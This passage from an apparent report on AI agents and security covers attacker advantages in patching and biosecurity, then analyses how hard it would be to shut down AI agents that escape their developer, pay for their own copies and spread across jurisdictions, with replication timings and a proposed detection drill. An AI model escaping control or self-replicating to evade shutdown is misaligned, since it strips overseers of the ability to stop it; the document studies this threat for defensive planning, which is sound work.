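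| Flaws found by each side, out of 100 | Known only to attackers | Usable against an organisation with no updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 90 | 9 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

Searching for flaws eventually makes an organisation safe if it installs each repair promptly, but an organisation that never installs them stays exposed to every flaw found. The last column is a worst case, because some repairs are hard to turn into attacks and most organisations install updates eventually.

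WannaCry spread in 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. That year, the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March and fixed it within days, except in one old application it had overlooked. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice the intrusion and shut it down. The attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans.

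Agents could have searched Equifax's systems for forgotten software, but extra workers, human or AI, would have helped only if managers had used what they found. An audit years before the breach had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic updates, and the company had not acted on it.

Murphy and Stone argue that such organisations have mostly been safe because attackers had too few skilled people to target them and feared arrest. Agents remove the labour shortage, and they may leave fewer traces of the personal habits that investigators use to identify an attacker. The cheap break-ins at over 100 websites in October 2026 fit this prediction. Murphy and Stone expect many organisations to invest in defence only after an attack has hurt them.

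### Defences that need physical work

Attackers can have a lasting advantage where defenders can't repair a weakness by changing software. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a very capable protein prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity, and adds that AI may increase that advantage.

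More agents could help design a treatment, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. An attacker also has to do physical work, so controls on materials and laboratories could do more good than more defending agents.

### Stopping agents that nobody controls

If agents escaped from their developer and began to cover their own costs, no single authority could switch them all off. The developer controls only its own machines. A cloud company can close accounts only on its own servers, and police can usually seize computers only within their own country. Even the shutdown controls that the AI Kill Switch Act would require could not reach copies running elsewhere.

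The time these bodies would have to act depends on how the agents spread. In the earlier example of rented machines, companies would have 150 days on average to remove each copy before it could pay for another, or 15 days if adding a copy cost only $150. In Air and colleagues' demonstration on poorly defended machines, each new copy took about 54 minutes. A request to a foreign court might be fast enough if companies had 150 days, but it would be too slow if agents copied themselves every 54 minutes.

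An order to disconnect networks would stop law-abiding companies first, including those helping with the response, while machines whose owners ignored the order kept running. Targeted shutdowns would do less damage, but they require a record of where the agents' copies are. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that authorised overseers, and perhaps automated systems, should be able to interrupt an agent and all the work it has passed to others, and to resume them safely after a false alarm. But agents that had deliberately left the monitored market would not appear in its records.

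International coordination is at an early stage. According to an essay published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, no framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents interact with those of other companies. The essay suggests that the International Telecommunication Union, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could coordinate secure places for such tests, though none of these bodies can order a data centre to shut down.

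The July incident did not test a response of this kind, because the models never left OpenAI's computers. Researchers could test part of it with a drill, placing harmless programs on rented machines in several countries, with the hosting companies' agreement, and measuring how long the companies took to find and remove them. If removal took longer on average than a copy of an agent needs to earn enough to pay for another, the companies would be too slow to stop a real population from growing.
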